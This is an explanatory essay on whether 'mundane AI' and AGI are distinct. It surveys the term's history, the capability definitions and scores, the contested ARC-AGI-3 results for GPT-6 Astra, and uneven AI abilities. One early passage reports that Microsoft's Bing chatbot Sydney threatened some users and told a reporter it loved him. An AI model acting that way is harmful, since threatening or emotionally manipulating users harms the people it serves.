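# Mundane AI and AGI: whether the distinction is well defined

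## What the contrast between mundane AI and AGI claims

"Mundane AI" means artificial intelligence in its everyday uses and harms, in a world that otherwise changes at its usual pace. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though writers disagree about which tasks, which humans and what test to use. Many forecasts and policies treat mundane AI as a useful product with ordinary faults, and AGI as the start of rapid and possibly dangerous change.

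### Mundane utility

Zvi Mowshowitz, who has written a weekly report on AI since early 2023, builds the contrast into his table of contents. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the issue of 3 December, begins with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and goes on to "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". Language models are the systems behind chatbots, and they learn by predicting the next word of a text. Danger to humanity has its own headings much further down, such as "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" and "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" in *AI #189*. The contents of *AI #188* don't start with the utility heading, but the phrase "mundane utility" goes back to the first issue.

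In that issue, *AI #1*, one product raised both kinds of question. Microsoft had just added a chatbot, known as Sydney, to its search engine Bing. Sydney threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, and Mowshowitz gave most of the issue to what had gone wrong. A separate section, "Mundane Utility", covered whether chat would replace the search bar. A chatbot has the advantage of keeping track of earlier questions, but it is slower to read than a list of results, leaves less obvious room for advertising, and makes things up. In one check that Mowshowitz cited, 7 of 15 answers about recent news contained errors.

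"Mundane" in this usage can describe hard tasks as well as easy ones. In January 2026 Mowshowitz opened the utility section of *AI #151* with an AI tool's solution to an open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, followed by a new theorem in algebraic geometry. The same section of *AI #191* included a tenant's proof of having paid the rent, the baking time for chicken wings, and the news that 58% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected its model Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. In all these entries, somebody gets, or expects to get, something useful out of the system.

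Other writers have also applied "mundane" to risk. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview on AI policy, sets "mundane AI safety" beside the prevention of catastrophes. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that "normal" in the phrase "AI as normal technology" is not meant as "mundane or predictable".

### Where the term AGI came from

AGI was originally contrasted with narrow AI rather than mundane AI. Narrow AI systems each do one task or one family of tasks. The founders of AI research in the 1950s hoped to simulate intelligence as a whole. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, researchers struggled to make progress towards that goal and got much further with machines for particular jobs, such as playing chess or driving a car.

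Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, was among those who wanted to revive the older ambition. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he says he took his doctorate in mathematics partly because the computer science departments of the 1980s worked on narrow AI. He privately called what he wanted to build "real AI". Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title was too provocative, since narrow AI is real as well, and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

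The obvious alternative to "AGI" at the time was "strong AI". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, gives two reasons for avoiding it. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for a program like Deep Blue that plays chess very strongly, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also had doubts about "AGI", noting that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. Kaj Sotala has since argued against the term.

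Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper, now on the Foresight Institute's website. The paper is about how new technologies, including weapons, might set off an arms race or a war. A contributor to AI Stack Exchange quotes a passage in which Gubrud says such systems matter because they can replace human brains in jobs from running a factory to planning a battle. So the earliest known use of the phrase already linked a kind of machine to a large and dangerous effect.

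Goertzel's circle, by contrast, used "AGI" to name an ambition, and nobody at that stage needed an exact criterion for when it would be fulfilled. People who thought their field should "dream big again", as Musser put it in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026), adopted the term. Goertzel and Bruce Klein held a workshop in Bethesda in 2006, where, Goertzel told Muehlhauser, he found that many researchers had AGI projects but kept quiet about them because they feared for their reputations. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel kept these meetings open to every technical approach because he wanted to separate the goal from any particular way of reaching it.

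### Generality, level and effect

Later uses of "AGI" conflate several properties that need separate names. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and level of performance is how well it does them. Musser writes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, combines great generality with very high performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or something else, such as consciousness.

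By contrast, Holden Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects, which must be as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever the AI's abilities.

### Four readings of the contrast

A person who separates mundane AI from AGI may have any of four differences in mind.

One reading is that mundane AI and AGI are different kinds of system. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes a range that starts with programs built for a single domain, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures. General-purpose systems such as Claude, which can take on tasks nobody specifically trained them for, are further along. "Full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and also learns new skills and applies them in new fields. If the dividing line is between narrow and general systems,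 an ordinary chatbot is already on the AGI side, and so are most of Mowshowitz's examples of mundane utility. If the line is at full AGI, mundane AI includes a very wide range of systems. This reading therefore has to specify how capable a system must be to count as AGI, as well as how general.

The contrast may instead be about size of effect. In 2023 Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, advised readers on mortgages, careers and children by asking what each choice would be worth in a "normal" future, with "useful but non-transformational AI", and in a radically altered one. The normal future has powerful language models and better search in it, but they leave the basic state of play alone. Size is a matter of degree, however. Mowshowitz discusses, under the mundane heading, a paper by Ali Merali projecting that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade.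 As he reconstructs the sum, AI applies to 20% of tasks, labour makes up 57% of costs, and productivity in the affected tasks grows by 175%:

0.20 × 0.57 × 1.75 ≈ 0.20

He objects that AI will soon apply to a larger share of tasks and will do some of them entirely, at which point the gain per worker has no obvious ceiling. If the inputs are raised far enough, a calculation about mundane utility becomes one about transformation, and no particular step marks the change.

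Other people use the contrast to mean two phases in time, a slow one now and a fast one later. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* supports this with the example of a virus. An outbreak dies away if each patient infects 0.9 others on average, but it can sweep through a population if each infects 1.1. The small change makes an enormous difference because it crosses a threshold. The essay proposes that AI may be nearing a similar threshold, as the first technology more adaptable than people. In this sense the contrast is a claim about when and how fast change happens, and it would be false if change came steadily, even if the total change were huge.

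On the last reading, the contrast is about what a developer is trying to do. According to *Positive visions for AI*, the founders of both DeepMind and OpenAI set out explicitly to build AGI. In testimony to the Canadian Parliament, available on openparliament.ca, a witness said of today's companies that "you can call it AGI or something else", but they are talking about technology that would make all cognitive labour economically redundant. A firm with a more modest aim might want only to build a good transcription service. But a company can sell an everyday assistant to fund its work on AGI, so its aim cannot be inferred from its product.

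People who rely on the contrast usually assume that these differences go together, so that the general system also has enormous effects, starts the fast phase and fulfils the developers' aim. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay for animal advocates, presents the strongest form of this view. It argues that AGI replaces human labour and judgement in every domain, and that there is no plausible middle ground in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming continues.

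A system can be mundane in some of these four senses but not in others, so people who agree on all the facts about it can still classify it differently. Suppose a company builds a successor to AlphaFold that designs medicines and does nothing else. Over thirty years, its medicines end most infectious disease and add decades to the average life. By kind of system, this is narrow AI. By size of effect, it might well count as transformative. Whether it opens a new phase depends on the pace of change. Gains that arrive evenly over thirty years involve no sudden acceleration, just as farming changed human life enormously but took thousands of years to spread. By its aim, the project was always mundane, because the company only wanted to sell medicines.

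The opposite mismatch is also possible. The ways Mowshowitz thought the future might stay normal include AI no longer improving, and regulation and other barriers keeping it out of much of life and the economy. In the second case, the systems could be highly general and capable while the world changed little. A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* suggests that a collection of narrow, clever tools might be enough for company bosses to leave high-level strategy to AI, even though that sounds like a world with AGI.

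### Four tests for a usable line

A dividing line does not have to be perfectly sharp to be useful. It does have to pass four tests:

1. People who apply it agree on most cases.
2. Someone can observe that a system, or the world, has crossed it.
3. Crossing it marks a change in something that matters, such as safety, wages or the pace of research.
4. People can apply it beforehand, while there is still time to act on the answer.

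Many familiar dividing lines do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. The legal age of adulthood is easy to agree on, easy to check and known years ahead, but it fits maturity poorly because people don't become mature on a particular birthday. Legislators accept the poor fit because every court can apply the rule.

Regulators have drawn at least one similar line for AI. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Engineers can count these operations, would mostly agree on the total, and can estimate it before training starts. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Samuel Hammond welcomed the threshold as a way to single out the laboratories working on AGI and superintelligence. David Vorick thought it was a valid proxy for capability for now, but said the link might weaken. The threshold is weakest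 on the third test, because it measures the computation used to train a model, and a better training method could produce a more capable model with less computation.

Transformative AI has the reverse profile. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution matters by definition, but economic statistics would reveal it only after the time for precautions had passed. Full AGI, as Keep the Future Human defines it, would presumably matter too, but people would struggle to agree that it had arrived. Humans differ so much in any given skill that there is no single human level to compare a machine with, and no examiner could test "essentially all cognitive tasks".

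A line about phases can do better on timing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, defines "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". As Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193* (2026), the company warned in a revised share prospectus that it might meet that definition imminently. So it had written the line down in advance and thought it could see the crossing coming. Observing the crossing is harder, because working out how much of the progress is attributable to AI requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without it, and outsiders have fewer of the figures needed for that.

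The third and fourth tests are hard to pass together because what people can measure early differs from what they care about. The early measures are mostly properties of a system, such as its training or its score on an examination. People care mostly about effects, which come later and depend on what firms, governments and users do. Only a forecast connects the two, and people often disagree about that forecast. How much this matters depends on who is using the distinction. Two forecasters settling a bet can wait for the effect, and need above all to agree on whether it has happened. A regulator who wants precautions in place before the effect occurs may have to settle for a crude measure that is available in time.

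## AGI defined by what a system can do

Capability definitions classify a system only by what it can do, regardless of its economic effects or its developer's aims. In principle, a regulator could therefore apply one before the system reaches the public. To be usable, a definition has to specify which tasks count, which humans set the standard, and how to run the comparison. The five best-known definitions differ on these points, and most leave at least one unspecified.

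### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that does well only while a person steers it. The charter doesn't specify a test, a way to add up work, or which humans a system has to beat. Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026) that company definitions like this one could refer to the best human at each task, a human picked at random, or an average. Most adults have never drafted a contract, so a system could easily beat the average adult at drafting one and still be no use to a law firm.

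It is also unclear whether "work" includes physical work. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, doubt that OpenAI means it to, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. They add that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. They also say a definition based on economic value seems to require a system to be in use before anyone can judge whether it is AGI. Some critics go further and say the definition describes the world rather than a system.

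Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed an "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent passes the test for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for transformative AI is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money. That would also be a fair reading of "most economically valuable work", but running the test across a whole economy would be a huge undertaking.

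OpenAI now gives AGI less prominence. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year deal less with a future AGI and more with the present.

### Levels of performance and Legg's minimal AGI

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to replace the single finish line with a series of stages. They classify systems on a grid. One column is for narrow systems and the other for general ones, and the rows show how well a system performs:

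| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Ordinary software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Levels of AGI" (2023) classifies the chess program Deep Blue as a Virtuoso narrow system and AlphaFold as a Superhuman one. It rates ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" and lists no general systems at the higher levels.

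To be general, a system must manage a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The comparison group depends on the task. For writing in English it is literate adults, and for contract law it would presumably be people who can draft a contract. The grid rates a system on what it could do, even if the law or public opinion prevents it from doing so, and regardless of how it gets its results. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. They place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at Virtuoso.

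The grid still has no standard set of tasks, and its designers acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose criticism appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object that the two columns make generality a yes-or-no matter. They propose five degrees of it, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well an outside judge could apply various definitions of AGI, raises the more practical objection that there is no fixed procedure for choosing the benchmarks or revising the levels, and that both are decided by a company with its own systems to classify.

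Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel and helped design the grid, defines AGI more simply as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He calls this standard "minimal AGI". It doesn't require a system to match a great composer or physicist, because typical people can't do that either. Morris and colleagues classify this standard as Competent AGI, though they note that the definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

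Legg and others at Google DeepMind have since worked out much of a test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, an examiner gives the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The examiner then works out what percentage of these adults the system beats in each faculty.

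The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no total score. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. Burnell and colleagues don't say that a system above the median on all ten would be AGI. They compare systems with ordinary adults, which is a less demanding standard than the 2023 grid's comparison with people who have the relevant skill. The test is unfinished, because good benchmarks are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

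### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that does at least as well as a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from a century of test results. Ten broad abilities each count for 10% of a total score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

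Each ability has smaller parts. In mathematics, for instance, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2% each. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, earned 4% in mathematics, while GPT-5 earned the full 10% in 2025. The totals were 27% and 57%:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
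| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. The memory storage tasks, for example, include repeating an address from earlier in the day and remembering the plot of a film from last weekend. GPT-5 scored zero on these, although it got full marks for calculus. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness".

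The scale has no fixed test. Anyone can grade a system by hand against the task descriptions, using the best tests available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. They also say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, which is more than a college degree implies, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of AGI on this scale. The total can also mislead, because a system could score 90% overall and zero for memory storage, which would in effect be amnesia. The researchers therefore recommend publishing all ten scores.

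"A Definition of AGI" warns of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a developer can paste months of documents into a model's input because the model cannot remember them, or let it search the web because it cannot reliably recall facts.

### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks measuring skill itself is a mistake. As Fletcher and Khan summarize his 2019 argument, a developer can produce skill at a task with enough training data, and this reveals little about how the system would handle an unfamiliar task. Building on Chollet's definition, the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, using no more resources than they need.

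The foundation's tests consist of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series, is a collection of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go", so that prior knowledge would not help. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) reports 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are for the organisers' own evaluations and 55 are for competitions.

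The score depends on how many actions the player takes. Thinking between actions is free. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and a system needs a larger number, *a*, its score for the level is:

(*h* / *a*)²

In an example from *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% of the credit. At ten times the baseline, it would earn 1%. This squared penalty makes it hard to score well by trying everything. Later levels carry more weight, and uncompleted levels earn nothing.

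The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. It is the median number of actions among those who completed the level, so people who gave up don't affect it. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average player gets. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

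### GPT-6 Astra and the announcements of September 2026

The best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, presented as the possible arrival of AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing". OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not come.

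Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said after the release that "AGI has arrived". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* also quotes him as saying that AGI already exists "for many tasks" and that such milestones are "kind of senseless at this point". The qualification "for many tasks" is hard to reconcile with the word "general" in AGI. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had made a similar suggestion earlier in 2026. Fletcher and Khan report that she cited Claude's programming, which was on a par with that of Anthropic's top engineers.

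A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, a scholarly society, compared the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Its paper, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one. The tests range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. For Turing's game, the paper relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities in the comparison.

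The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra had just produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The proof had not yet been independently checked when the society wrote. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't count towards Astra's generality.

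### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember between steps.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes to itself and carry them forward, but the harness discards the private reasoning that led to each action. OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. At every turn, Sol had to work out the game again from the record of its moves and some brief notes, and once the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and used a summary instead of dropping old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from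 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's second harness does the same for Astra.

How much Astra was allowed to reason before acting made much less difference with the second harness. Across six settings, from no reasoning to the maximum, its scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the second harness and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one. This suggests that Astra could work out the games well enough and that its main difficulty with the standard harness was retaining what it had worked out.

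*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article in The Next Web, treats the gap as a reason to distrust OpenAI's announcement. It argues that because the same model gets 62.7% with the test's own software, the rest of the score must come from the scaffolding. OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning in view and that its products let them do this. It argues that a test without that reasoning measures a system nobody uses.

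Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system because its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator, so they propose giving the human participants the same tools. On ARC-AGI-3, every human player could remember the plan behind the last move. A harness that keeps Astra's reasoning gives it the same ability, so 99.9% is the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own programs, but it attributes those results to the model and its tools together because the human players had no such help.

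The standard harness remains useful for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes, and Astra does not meet that standard.

Even a score of 99.9% doesn't establish that Astra learns as efficiently as a human in every sense. With the reasoning kept, and at its maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but actions are only one of the resources a learner uses. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the bill covers each of the 55 games once. Human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Speaking of current systems in general, Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent machine shouldn't need to read the entire internet first. The action count leaves out that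 reading because it starts when the system first encounters the game.

### Does Astra qualify?

The least demanding definition comes from Agüera y Arcas, who told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. On that view, a broad range of abilities is enough for AGI, so Astra qualifies, as do the chatbots of 2023.

The definition in OpenAI's charter is much harder to apply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use, and 40.9% on the company's own data science tasks. These scores don't suggest that Astra could take over most jobs unsupervised. But the tables compare it with other models, not with people, who might also do badly, and none of the tests samples paid work as a whole. Including physical work would make the standard harder to meet but wouldn't settle the question,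 because the charter says "most" work, so a system could qualify without being able to do some physical jobs, such as plumbing.

Astra is at least Emerging AGI on DeepMind's grid. Whether it is Competent AGI depends on how many tasks a system must do to count as general, which the grid doesn't specify. It is harder to show that Astra meets Legg's definition than that it doesn't, because a single ordinary task Astra couldn't do would count against it, while showing that it passes requires testing every faculty. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. This is a weak objection to calling Astra minimal AGI, since most people couldn't do what Goertzel does either.

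Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Astra's result depends on how the grader scores memory. During a long job in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes when its input fills up and can search earlier messages. If a grader asks for an address mentioned much earlier in the same job, Astra may well be able to give it. But if the grader treats the notes as a "contortion" (a workaround for a missing ability) and gives nothing for memory storage, Astra can score at most 90%.

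| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | So were the chatbots of 2023 |
| OpenAI's charter | Cannot be settled; doubtful | No test covers a fair sample of paid work |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Cannot be settled | There is no standard set of tasks |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Cannot be settled | Several faculties lack good tests |
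| 100% score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Cannot be settled; no, if notes don't count as memory | Someone has to grade all ten abilities |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human (Chollet) | Cannot be settled | ARC-AGI-3 covers only one kind of skill |

ARC Prize's staff accept that Astra beat the human baseline, but they don't claim that it is an AGI. They had said from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games in the test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

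### Facts and choices

More testing would resolve some of these disagreements. Examiners could test whether Astra outperforms the median bookkeeper, or remembers what a user said three days earlier. It is also not known how much Astra practised on similar puzzles during training. The foundation suspects that models had such practice for its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour codes without anyone having mentioned them. If Astra practised a great deal, its score would mean much less under Chollet's definition, but the charter's definition does not depend on how a system became good at its work.

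Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew everything about Astra. ARC Prize, OpenAI and The Next Web all accept both ARC-AGI-3 scores but disagree about which one describes "the system". Experiments also can't settle whether to compare a machine with skilled professionals or with people who have finished school, or whether great strength in mathematics makes up for a poor memory. These are choices about what "AGI" should mean, and a sensible choice depends on the purpose. For example, an employer wants to know how Astra performs with all its tools, while a researcher comparing training methods may want to hold everything but the model constant.

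The dispute about notes and memory has elements of both. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers by changing its parameters or by writing things down is a detail, as long as it learns and adapts as people expect. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, partly because they want to measure the underlying ability. They also predict that feeding a model ever longer inputs will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. An employer could test whether written notes solve that problem by giving Astra a job for a month and checking whether it still makes its first week's mistakes in the fourth week.

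## Uneven abilities and the vague boundary of AGI

The abilities of AI systems don't all improve together, which makes it harder to say when a system has reached human level. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "jaggedness" to a 2023 study of office workers, in which the tasks AI could take over were not reliably the ones people found easy. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote about "jagged intelligence" in 2024, contrasting it with human abilities, which mostly improve together from birth to adulthood (The Indian Express, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*).

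### A famous proof and an unfinished jigsaw puzzle

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which mathematicians use to estimate how often prime numbers occur. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

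The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, ran several independent checking programs and certified the proof the next day. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach. Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and no human yet fully understands the result.

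METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on the same day. Its researchers had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

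Models have also done badly at more routine work. The AA-Briefcase test gives a model an office project that runs over several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. The stronger models satisfied the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. This is a strict standard, and a human team might miss some requirements too, but no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks.

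Jigsaw puzzles were harder still. In July 2026 the screenwriter John August photographed some puzzle pieces and asked OpenAI's Codex, and then Claude, to find the ones that fit together (August, 2026, *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*). Claude had a good plan, which was to trace each side of a piece as a curve and look for a second curve that followed the same cut from the opposite side. But many of the matches it proposed were physically impossible, and it never completed even the border of a 100-piece puzzle. Codex did solve one 36-piece puzzle at the first attempt, when the pieces were clean digital images and already the right way up. The trial was informal, and August accepts that someone else might get better results.

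Karpathy attributes jaggedness to how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his view that writing and consulting improve more slowly because they lack a clear measure of success. METR's results fit this explanation, since the models did worst on tasks where success was a matter of judgement.

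It can't be the whole explanation, though, because a finished jigsaw puzzle is very easy to check. August suspects that nobody has tried to teach the models to do jigsaws. One study he cites supports this, since models that began close to random guessing on the simplest puzzles became almost perfect after training on them. Such a weakness may only mean that developers haven't yet worked on the task, and it can disappear quickly once they do, so the list of things AI cannot do changes a good deal from year to year. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best model on a clock-reading test was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people, and that 42 of 53 models advised walking to a car wash 50 metres away, which would leave the car at home. Both results come from early 2026 or before, and newer models may well do better.

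### Generality, level and the floor

Because generality is separate from level of performance, Agüera y Arcas can count even the early chatbots as AGI. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. Predicting the next word of any text takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that does it well can attempt an open-ended set of other tasks. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the most important parts of AGI existed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in the journal Nature in which four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics came to a similar conclusion. On this view, Claude's trouble with the Snoopy puzzle doesn't count against its generality, because it understood the task and attempted it, even though it performed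 poorly.

Separating performance from generality is useful, but it doesn't settle whether a system with uneven abilities is AGI, because such a system performs at different levels on different tasks. How general it is depends on the level of performance required. Claude can attempt almost any task that involves text, but it can do fewer of them as well as a typical adult, and fewer still as well as the best specialist.

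Morris and colleagues' paper on jaggedness proposes a way to put numbers on the unevenness. For each task, it compares the model's score *x* with the human average *μ* and divides by the standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A *z* of 0 is the human average. Very large values are capped at a limit such as 3, so that one superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values across all tasks. It is zero for a model that is equally good or bad at everything.

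The paper works this out for two of Google's models on two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual puzzles (*z*) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model did better on both tests and was less jagged, because it improved most where the older one was weak. Two tests are far too few to show whether AI in general is becoming less jagged, and the paper uses the figures only as an illustration.

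Morris and colleagues suggest thinking of AGI as a floor, a minimum level of ability across the whole range of tasks, with spikes of higher ability rising above it. They conclude that jaggedness doesn't make the concept obsolete. But the height of the floor depends on which tasks are on the list. A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis may have a very low floor if the list includes jigsaw puzzles. The floor can also be a poor guide to consequences. Morris and colleagues accept that a few high spikes in the right areas could transform society long before a system was competent at everything.

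### Kaj Sotala's case for dropping the term

Kaj Sotala, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks "AGI" used to be a useful term but no longer is. When Goertzel and others adopted it, the word "general" was enough to distinguish their project from narrow AI, because nothing else was general.

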